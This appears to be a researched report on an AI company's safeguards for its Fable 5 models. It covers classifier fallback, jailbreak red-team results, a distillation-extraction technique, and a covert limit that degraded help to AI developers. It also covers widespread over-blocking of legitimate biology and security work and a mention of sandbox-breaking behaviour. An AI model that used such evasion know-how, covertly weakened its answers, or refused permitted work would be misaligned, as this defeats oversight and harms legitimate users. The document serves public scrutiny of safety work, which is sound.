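| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, problems human experts solved | 83.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems they could not solve | 46.1 | 29.6 | 40.0 |
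| Structural biology | 87.2 | 81.6 | 79.0 |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| ProteinGym Hard | 44.8 | 43.1 | 39.6 |
| SingleCellBench (gene activity in single cells) | 59.3 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Finding and fixing errors in lab protocols | 66.7 | 69.6 | 59.6 |
| LABBench2, questions about patents | 79.8 | 64.3 | 68.8 |

### Why Opus 4.8 answered most biology questions

By the time of Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow range of questions was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and the company worried that well-resourced groups might use them for very dangerous research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

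Such groups can disguise their work as ordinary research because the two often look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate such work from weapons research, and waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and most chemistry questions sent to Opus 4.8 as well.

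The objection to the block is that it shut out the people who could do the most good with the model. Anthropic acknowledged it had known the block would frustrate legitimate biology users. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly for health and education questions, but Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The main way around the block was a small access program for vetted researchers.

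Judging by the table, a biologist who got Opus 4.8 instead was using a model that scored between one and 11 points lower on these tests. The block therefore hinders legitimate users less than it first appears to, but it also protects less, since a malicious user would get Opus 4.8 too. Mythos 5's steadiness with misleading data and some specialists' view that it could do a consultant's work are harder to measure, but they are the best argument for the block. Anthropic did not publish a version of the rice exercise with Opus 4.8, which would have shown more directly how much help the block withholds.

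### Later judgments

Anthropic has kept the same position since June. It treated Opus 5, released in July, as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's August risk report estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor would try to develop a new weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. Multiplying these ranges together for about ten threat actors gives the report's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. thezvi thought the estimate for use or release was far too low, especially for accidents. The top of the overall range is already alarming, since Anthropic was considering weapons that could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19.

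The August report also revealed that the biology classifiers were off for about 133 million exchanges from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web. The exchanges were between Claude models and some 50,000 contractors who were helping to train them. Anthropic had another model search the exchanges, and staff who read a selection found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap closed before Fable 5 came out, but Anthropic thought it made similar undiscovered problems more likely. It also raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 depends on the classifiers working, so an 11-month failure seriously weakens that case.

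In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either, and kept the same biology safeguards. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found, an error that only someone who knows the field would notice. It also made plans that ignored limits the user had set, such as the available staff and laboratory space. Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5.

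*Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry. One gave it a score of zero, while the other two compared it to a knowledgeable expert. A few more reviewers could have changed the overall assessment, since opinions differed so widely and the model is so close to the threshold. The review also objects that Anthropic did not have an outside organization assess the chemical and biological risk, as METR had done for automated AI research.

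## How the classifiers send requests to Opus 4.8

The classifiers check every request to the public model. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### One request through the cyber safeguard

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to turn a browser crash into a working exploit. As the model processes the request, it produces activations, which are internal numbers that represent what it is working on. Anthropic runs a probe, a small detector trained to recognize certain patterns in those numbers, on all of Fable 5's traffic. If the probe finds nothing suspicious, the model answers as usual.

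The probe would almost certainly flag this request as suspicious and pass it to a second classifier, a language model trained for the job. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. If it blocks the conversation and the programmer is using one of Anthropic's own apps, the same request goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

Checking in two stages presumably saves a lot of computing power. Fable 5 has to calculate its activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation, and the second classifier, which needs more, runs only on the traffic the probe flags. The design may also make the system harder to get around. A jailbreak can disguise the wording of a request, but Fable 5 still has to interpret what the user wants in order to help, and the probe may detect that in the activations.

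Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including the user's latest message, saved memory, files and web search results. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The classifiers also check what Fable 5 writes and can stop it in the middle of a reply.

### Training and the safety margin

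Anthropic modeled the cyber safeguard on its earlier constitutional classifiers. Their "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content to allow or block, separate from the constitution that describes Claude's values. Anthropic develops training examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them. It can change what a classifier blocks by rewriting the rules, updating the examples and retraining.

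For the cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with a collection of exchanges that broke its rules. It altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, then repeatedly added new attacks written by automated red-teamers, AI systems that try to get past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considered them the main route to widespread abuse.

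Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets its own to let through only requests that look clearly safe, which means blocking some that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this range of blocked requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. The margin also weakens some jailbreaks, because one that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. To get a seriously harmful request through, a jailbreak has to get past the whole margin.

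### Blocked subjects and the distillation safeguard

At launch, fallback covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, with some frontier AI development added two days later. Developers who use the API, the interface through which their own software sends requests to Claude, see a label for the kind of block. The June 9 guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, lists three labels, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now lists five:

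| API label | What triggers it | In the June 9 guide | Charge if blocked before any output, as of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Exploits, malware and attack tools | Yes | No |
| bio | Dangerous lab methods and similar biology | Yes | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | No | Yes |
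| general_harms | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No | No |

As part of the distillation safeguard, the classifier blocks requests that try to extract Fable 5's full reasoning, under the label reasoning_extraction. Fable 5 reasons before it answers, but users can see only a summary of that reasoning. The full reasoning would help anyone training a copy of the model, because it shows how Fable 5 reaches an answer as well as the answer itself.

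Some ordinary software does the same thing by accident. A developer might tell the model to fill in a "scratchpad" before answering, or include a field called "reasoning" in the output format. Anthropic lists both as common causes of a block. Developers can still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. At launch, Anthropic sent suspected distillation to Opus 4.8. In the API, it no longer recommends a fallback model for these requests and tells developers to change the prompt.

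A classifier that looks at one conversation at a time is weak against distillation, because each request can look innocent. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also blocked a publicly documented technique in which distillers extracted Claude's reasoning by editing its earlier messages in a conversation while keeping the record of that reasoning. The block applies to API accounts created since September 1. It did not cover existing accounts at first, so their holders could presumably continue for a while.

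### What the user sees

Anthropic's apps switch to Opus automatically when a classifier flags a request. The app shows a notice that the model has switched and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. It then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The flagged request remains in the conversation and can trigger the classifiers again after the user switches back, so Anthropic suggests editing that message before retrying. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they choose what to do.

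By default, the API returns a refusal with one of the labels in the table instead of switching models. The refusal counts as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors could pass an empty reply to its users. Developers who want fallback have to turn it on. In June, they had to do so in every request, and Bricken and colleagues warned that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave the setting out.

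For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends any further requests in it that allow fallback straight to the same Opus model. This saves the developer from paying for attempts that would probably fail, but one mistaken flag can keep the user from Fable 5 for much more than one answer.

When the classifiers stop Fable 5 partway through a streamed reply, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already shown. If the developer requested the whole reply at once, the API leaves out Fable 5's partial text and Opus writes the reply from the beginning. In a job with several subagents, only the subagent that triggered the block switches to Opus.

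In some other Claude interfaces, which the system card does not name, fallback is automatic and the user can't change it. The system records each switch as a session event, an entry that software can read.

Anthropic promised that users would always know when a request had switched to Opus, but in other companies' products this depended partly on what those companies chose to display. In the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user of the code editor Cursor suspected that Opus was doing some of their work and asked about it. According to the reply, the editor still showed a request as Fable 5 after a switch, and users had to check their usage records to find out.

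At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before the model had written anything. By September it was charging for these blocks in three categories, to make it more expensive to test the safeguards with huge numbers of requests. It chose the categories with the fewest false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags). Cyber was not among them, which suggests that the cyber classifier still had more of them.

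### How often the classifiers trigger

Anthropic reported at launch that less than 5% of sessions fall back to Opus 4.8. That figure is an average, and the rate varies widely with the type of work. On ExploitBench, for example, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

On average, that flag came after 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. The early turns of an exploit attempt can look like ordinary programming, since the model has to read the code and set up its tools. Anthropic's launch post includes a graph of cyber tests in which a block ended the attempt, and Fable 5 made no progress on any of them. The turns before the flag were therefore probably of little use to an attacker. However, the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, which a real attacker would make.

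A rate per session says little about individual requests. As an illustration, assume that every session has 20 requests, that each request has the same chance *p* of triggering a classifier, and that the requests are independent. If 5% of sessions have at least one fallback, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.0026

About one request in 390 (0.26%) would trigger a classifier. At that rate, an agent that made 200 requests in a session would have a 40% chance of at least one fallback. Fable 5 is best at long jobs, so its heaviest users could trigger the classifiers much more often than they would expect from the 5% figure.

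The independence assumption is unrealistic because flagged material stays in the conversation and some people work on sensitive subjects all day. If flagged requests cluster in a few sessions, their true share could be well above 0.26%, even though most users would never have one.

Another invented example shows why even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests:

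- 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The classifier is right 99% of the time on both kinds of request, but harmless requests are so much more common that they account for most of the flags. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, about half the flags would be correct.

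This is a good argument for fallback as the standard response to a flag. If most flagged users are innocent, banning them or refusing to help would be hard to defend, while most of them lose relatively little by getting an answer from Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's report that the classifiers rarely interrupt people doesn't show that the interruptions are usually justified.

Since June, Anthropic has also monitored conversations after the fact by having Claude assess its own. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking the model whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

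With Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. This finding is better evidence that self-assessment adds something to the blocking classifiers, which can only act on what they detect at the time.

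### Complaints about harmless requests

Security specialists noticed the false positives almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, told TechCrunch that asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

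The blog post is easy to explain, since the classifiers check what the model reads and an article about an attack may contain the same code as an attack. Suiche's example is harder to defend, because Anthropic wants people to write secure code, and a programmer who leaves out the word "secure" to avoid the block may get a worse program. These individual reports show that such mistakes happened, but not how often.

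People also mean different things by a false positive. A penetration tester with a signed contract would call a blocked request a mistake, but Anthropic's rules deliberately cover penetration testing, so the classifier worked as intended. Blocking a request in the safety margin is an error that Anthropic has chosen to accept. The classifier has failed only when it blocks a request that is clearly harmless under Anthropic's rules. Better training can fix those failures, but the tester needs Anthropic to change its rules or verify who they are.

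Some users had more harmless requests blocked before the problem eased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in June that users might see more false positives as the company adapted the classifiers to new threats. When Fable 5 returned on July 1 after the export control directive, it had an additional cyber classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

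### Changes through Fable 5.2

Anthropic improved the biology classifier first. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. This work led to the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected the update to give doctors more help with clinical questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

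By then, that model was Opus 5 for biology and chemistry requests, while cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8. The split makes sense if the aim is to choose a model that is weak enough in the relevant field. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at finding software flaws, so sending it cyber requests would have given users more of the capability the classifiers were meant to restrict.

Anthropic changed the cyber classifiers with Fable 5.1 on September 1 to let the public model search for vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. The classifiers still redirect penetration testing and searches for flaws in binaries (compiled programs). This is a reasonable way to favor defenders, who usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary.

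Anthropic estimated that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. Elsewhere in the same post, it called this 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Some of the reduction comes from allowing work that the old rules prohibited, so blocks would have fallen even if the classifier were no better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones. Some may also reverse July's increase in false positives.

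The 85% reduction in biology has a similar problem. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks in its testing, but in September it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A student would notice the improvement under either description, but a professional biologist might notice very little.

Developers still had to plan for fallback. In its cloud documentation for Fable 5.1, Amazon warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on previous Claude models and tells customers to treat refusals as a main code path.

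Fable 5.2 reduced the blocks again in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. A lower block rate alone can't show that the safeguards are as strong, since a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same destinations as before, Opus 4.8 for cyber requests and Opus 5 for biology.

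Three weeks after that release, Anthropic decided that future models would need better filters. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

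Amodei also announced a separate delay to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei was prepared to extend it if he was not satisfied with the progress by January.

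The pause on releases is a change from June, when Anthropic accepted crude filters to release Fable 5 sooner. Outside pressure may have contributed, since the pause came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The pause applies only to new models, and Fable 5.2 remained available with its existing filters.

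## Tests of how hard the cyber safeguards are to break

Before the launch, Anthropic had outside testers and its own staff try to get hacking help from Fable 5 with the classifiers on. It did not expect the classifiers to stop every attempt, but wrote in the system card that it expected them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". In its launch post, it added that any remaining jailbreaks should be slow and costly enough for the company to detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

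The published tests measure how much work it takes to break the classifiers, but not how soon Anthropic would notice someone trying. A real attacker who kept triggering the classifiers might lose their account long before succeeding, while the testers could keep going.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter more

A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to do one forbidden task, such as exploiting a particular flaw, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all forbidden tasks. An attack on a company takes many steps, so an attacker with only task-specific jailbreaks might need a new one for each step the classifiers block. If each took five days to develop, an attack with ten blocked steps would take 50 days to prepare. An attacker would need to develop a universal jailbreak only once and could reuse it on the next target.

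After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. The rating combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack
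- how easily an attacker can find the technique

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall, even if it works on many tasks. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it then would have been serious, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes the June results harder to interpret. Anthropic chose test tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not a lack of skill. But an attacker who got Fable 5 to do one of these tasks would often gain little beyond what a weaker model could provide.

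### Results up to the launch

The tasks included exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. Most testers attacked Fable 5 or a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak by the launch on June 9.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts by June 5 | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
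| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
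| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not specified | No tasks completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful requests answered |

### The bounties and the 1,000 hours

Anthropic ran both bounties with the AI security company Gray Swan and paid participants for successful jailbreaks. Participants worked in Claude Code and could use other tools, including other AI models, as long as the model under attack did the key intellectual work. Both successful jailbreaks in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that also had legitimate uses.

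In its launch post, Anthropic claimed that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in "over 1,000 hours of testing". Its system card was less precise, estimating that the attempts in the public bounty represented "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, so most or all of those hours were spent testing a different model from the one Anthropic was releasing.

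The 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each on average, so many must have been quick tries. A crowd also learns less from 1,000 hours than a single team would, because each newcomer starts over. The result shows that a large group of motivated people found no easy universal jailbreak, but it is much weaker evidence about what a few experts could do with months of work and their own software.

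The rules also made the attack harder by denying participants two methods that real attackers can use. Participants couldn't automate their attempts on a large scale, because they had no API access, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

Opus 4.8 was a reasonable but imperfect substitute for Fable 5 in the bounty. Both used the same second-stage classifier, but each model needs its own probe, so Anthropic trained a separate one for Opus 4.8 on the same data. Either probe might catch requests that the other missed, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is better.

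The private bounty avoided this problem by using Fable 5, but 2,000 submissions are too few to be conclusive. In the public bounty, one attempt in 50,000 succeeded. At that rate, 2,000 submissions would produce an average of 0.04 successes. Even if Fable 5 were 25 times easier to break, the average would be one, with about a 37% chance of none. Anthropic attributed the low number of submissions to the program's short length and its requirements for verifying participants. Because the challenge was so difficult, Anthropic continued the private bounty as paid hourly work to keep people interested.

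### Anthropic's automated attacker

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse. In each run, the attacker tries to get another model to complete a short hacking task. Unlike the bounty participants, it can go back to an earlier point or start over when a classifier blocks it. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but 5% against Fable 5.

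This is the best evidence that the new safeguards were an improvement, because the attacker was the same each time and the target was Fable 5 itself. Anthropic did not consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, since some tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. One required little more than encrypting files on a remote server.

Someone who can't get Fable 5 to do a simple task can use Opus 4.8 instead, on which the automated attacker succeeded more than half the time. The new safeguards therefore matter most for work that Opus 4.8 does badly, such as writing reliable browser exploits, and this test contained little of that.

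Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its "production system" on more complex and realistic tasks. This wording presumably excludes Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit, which used Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards.

### What specialist teams managed

The Firefox exploit was the most serious success in the tests that had finished by the launch. Trajectory Labs developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards, then spent five days adapting it to the launch version. The firm also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but they didn't work on other tasks. It spent about five more days on a published jailbreak technique, which produced some answers to single questions and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

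Fable 5's underlying model is much better than Opus 4.8 at writing browser exploits, so the Firefox method would be far more useful to an attacker if it also worked on Fable 5. The system card doesn't report whether anyone tried it on Fable 5.

10a Labs and ALICE were the two firms that completed none of their tasks. 10a Labs found that the classifiers detected risky keywords and also detected the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces of it had appeared. ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

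The unnamed partner called Fable 5's safeguards the most robust it had tested. The model complied with none of its harmful requests, but the partner used only public jailbreak techniques. AISI tested the same launch version, and within a few hours its red-teamers developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws.

With about two more days of work, AISI sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task. It could not reliably get the model to complete a long one, but AISI was modifying the attack and thought that might work. AISI warned against using the hours it spent to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

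Anthropic's standard was that the safeguards should hold for several days. They failed within hours against single questions, but were still holding against complete attacks after about two days. AISI, the most successful tester, was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5.

Earlier tests give little reason to expect the safeguards to hold indefinitely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, though the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Davies attributed such gains to engineering work on safeguards and found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers had also found a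 universal jailbreak in its older safeguards, which led to a redesign. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It is more useful to know how much time and skill one would take, but the June tests give only a rough estimate.

### Results after the launch

A researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, according to Kovacs of SecurityWeek. The outputs that Fable 5 did not write could have come from a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. That is somewhat reassuring, but a review can miss an attack that looks like ordinary work.

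On June 30, Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It considered all the reported jailbreaks minor, including the one that had prompted the export control directive, because they reached only the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous requests. It also said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the original and updated safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no figures from those tests, so CAISI's assessment is hard to compare with AISI's more detailed findings. Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit new jailbreaks.

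Anthropic wrote in the September system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than saying it had found no universal jailbreak. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero for how easily an attacker can find it. So a universal jailbreak found by a government institute could be rated below "critical", unless Anthropic used its discretion to raise the rating.

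The September card also includes new tests of Fable 5.1:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did end with a working exploit, but a weaker model had supplied critical parts.
- 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got no working exploits in 24 scenarios. In a separate test, it got useful answers to two of 100 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and to none of 100 harmful questions.

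Anthropic added seven tasks to its own automated test, removed two old ones, and reran it. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Because the tasks changed, the new results aren't directly comparable with June's 5%.

Anthropic argued that a weaker model could probably have achieved the Trajectory Labs results without help from Fable 5.1. If so, the results would rate low on Anthropic's severity scale. But Anthropic presented this as an expectation and gave no test results for a weaker model.

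Neither the June 30 update nor the September card reports how AISI's unfinished attack on Fable 5 turned out.

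## The hidden limit on AI development work and the dispute over unequal access

In its launch post, Anthropic listed three areas in which a classifier would hand a Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The post did not mention a fourth restriction, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card. Fable 5 would give weaker help to people building frontier language models, and they would not know when this happened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes an immediate outcry. Within two days, Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it in place.

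### What the first system card disclosed

Willison (2026) quoted the passage at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, though Anthropic has since rewritten it. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development" and gave three examples. The first was building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares huge amounts of text and runs the first stage of training on it. The second was distributed training infrastructure, which splits that work among many processors. The third was designing accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations.

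On the other blocked subjects, a weaker model takes over and the user sees a notice. Here, Fable 5 would keep answering while Anthropic made it less effective. The company named three methods as examples:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that the developer adds to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
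- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small add-on to it, which is a cheap way to get a version that behaves differently.

Anthropic did not disclose how much worse the answers would be. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could still have been large. If they made up 0.1% of customers and used the model at the average rate, the limit would have applied to about 30% of their requests, or about 3% if they used it ten times as much.

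The hidden limit also made one of Anthropic's launch claims wrong for these users. The company had told customers that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in any session without a fallback. Under the hidden limit, Anthropic weakened the model without triggering a fallback, so these sessions still counted among the more than 95% that had none.

Anthropic's main stated reason was safety. It was concerned about speeding up AI development in general, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Futurism noted that Anthropic had published a report on AI that helps build its successors days before the launch. The first version of the passage referred to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited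 using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms mostly restrain customers who intend to obey them, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break them.

### Why researchers objected

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the criticism began within hours, some of it from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's work on machine learning without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, found it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Robert Scoble, a longtime technology blogger, had never seen the AI community so angry about a major release.

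Much of the anger was about trust. People who get a refusal can rephrase the question, use another model or do the work themselves, but people who get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it have no reason to do any of these things. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". He had no such objection to the cyber and biology classifiers, which he found frustrating but consistent. Anthropic also had little goodwill among developers, who had complained earlier in the year that it had quietly changed Claude Code for the worse.

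A hidden limit could also spoil research results. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to implement a new training method and the method performs badly. The idea may be poor, the model may have made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. If Anthropic weakened it, the researcher might abandon a good idea and never find out. Tests of how well AI does AI research would have the same problem, since a low score for Fable 5 might reflect the limit rather than the model's ability. Some critics feared that the model would insert bugs. The passage described only reduced effectiveness, but users could not confirm that the limit did nothing else.

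*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that hiding the limit would have made its errors harder to correct. Anthropic's earlier classifiers often flagged harmless requests, and they improved partly because users noticed and complained. Users couldn't have reported mistakes they didn't see, so Anthropic would have lost those reports and some of the pressure to fix its errors. It could also have widened the limit later, and outsiders couldn't have distinguished this from a general decline in quality.

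The essay also questions whether anyone can clearly define "frontier LLM development". Much technical safety research involves training language models or studying how they work internally, which uses some of the same tools. The author had spoken with many friends in safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. If that reaction was common, the 0.03% estimate greatly understated the limit's effect, because it also deterred people whose requests would never have triggered it.

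Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that a model could become "a bit dumb" when a researcher's project on cancer or Alzheimer's disease turned to AI. Most medical projects don't need a new pretraining pipeline, so the limit, as Anthropic described it, wouldn't have affected them. Neyshabur's example is more convincing as a warning about a classifier that flags too much.

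#### The commercial objection

Other critics doubted that safety was the real motive. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public shortly before the launch, and its limit restricted competitors while its own researchers could still use the full model. Ball wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that labs use to justify monopolistic behavior. Lambert saw both reasonable safety rules and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".

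Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, argued that the policy was the opposite of safe. He said that if the leading laboratory uses its best model for AI research and hinders everyone else, the frontier still advances and the leader gets further ahead. He proposed instead that the laboratory with the top model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

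Howard's criticism works well against Anthropic's first reason, the overall pace of development, because Anthropic was one of the companies setting that pace. It works less well against the second, that other developers might take fewer precautions. His proposal would slow the leader only until a rival caught up, and the rival could then advance the frontier unless it had signed the same agreement.

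### The case for hiding it

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the limit until it withdrew the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post on X in which the company argued that a visible safeguard takes time to develop because people can probe it and it must therefore be robust, while a hidden one can have a narrower target. By this reasoning, hiding the limit allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 quickly and interrupt very few harmless requests.

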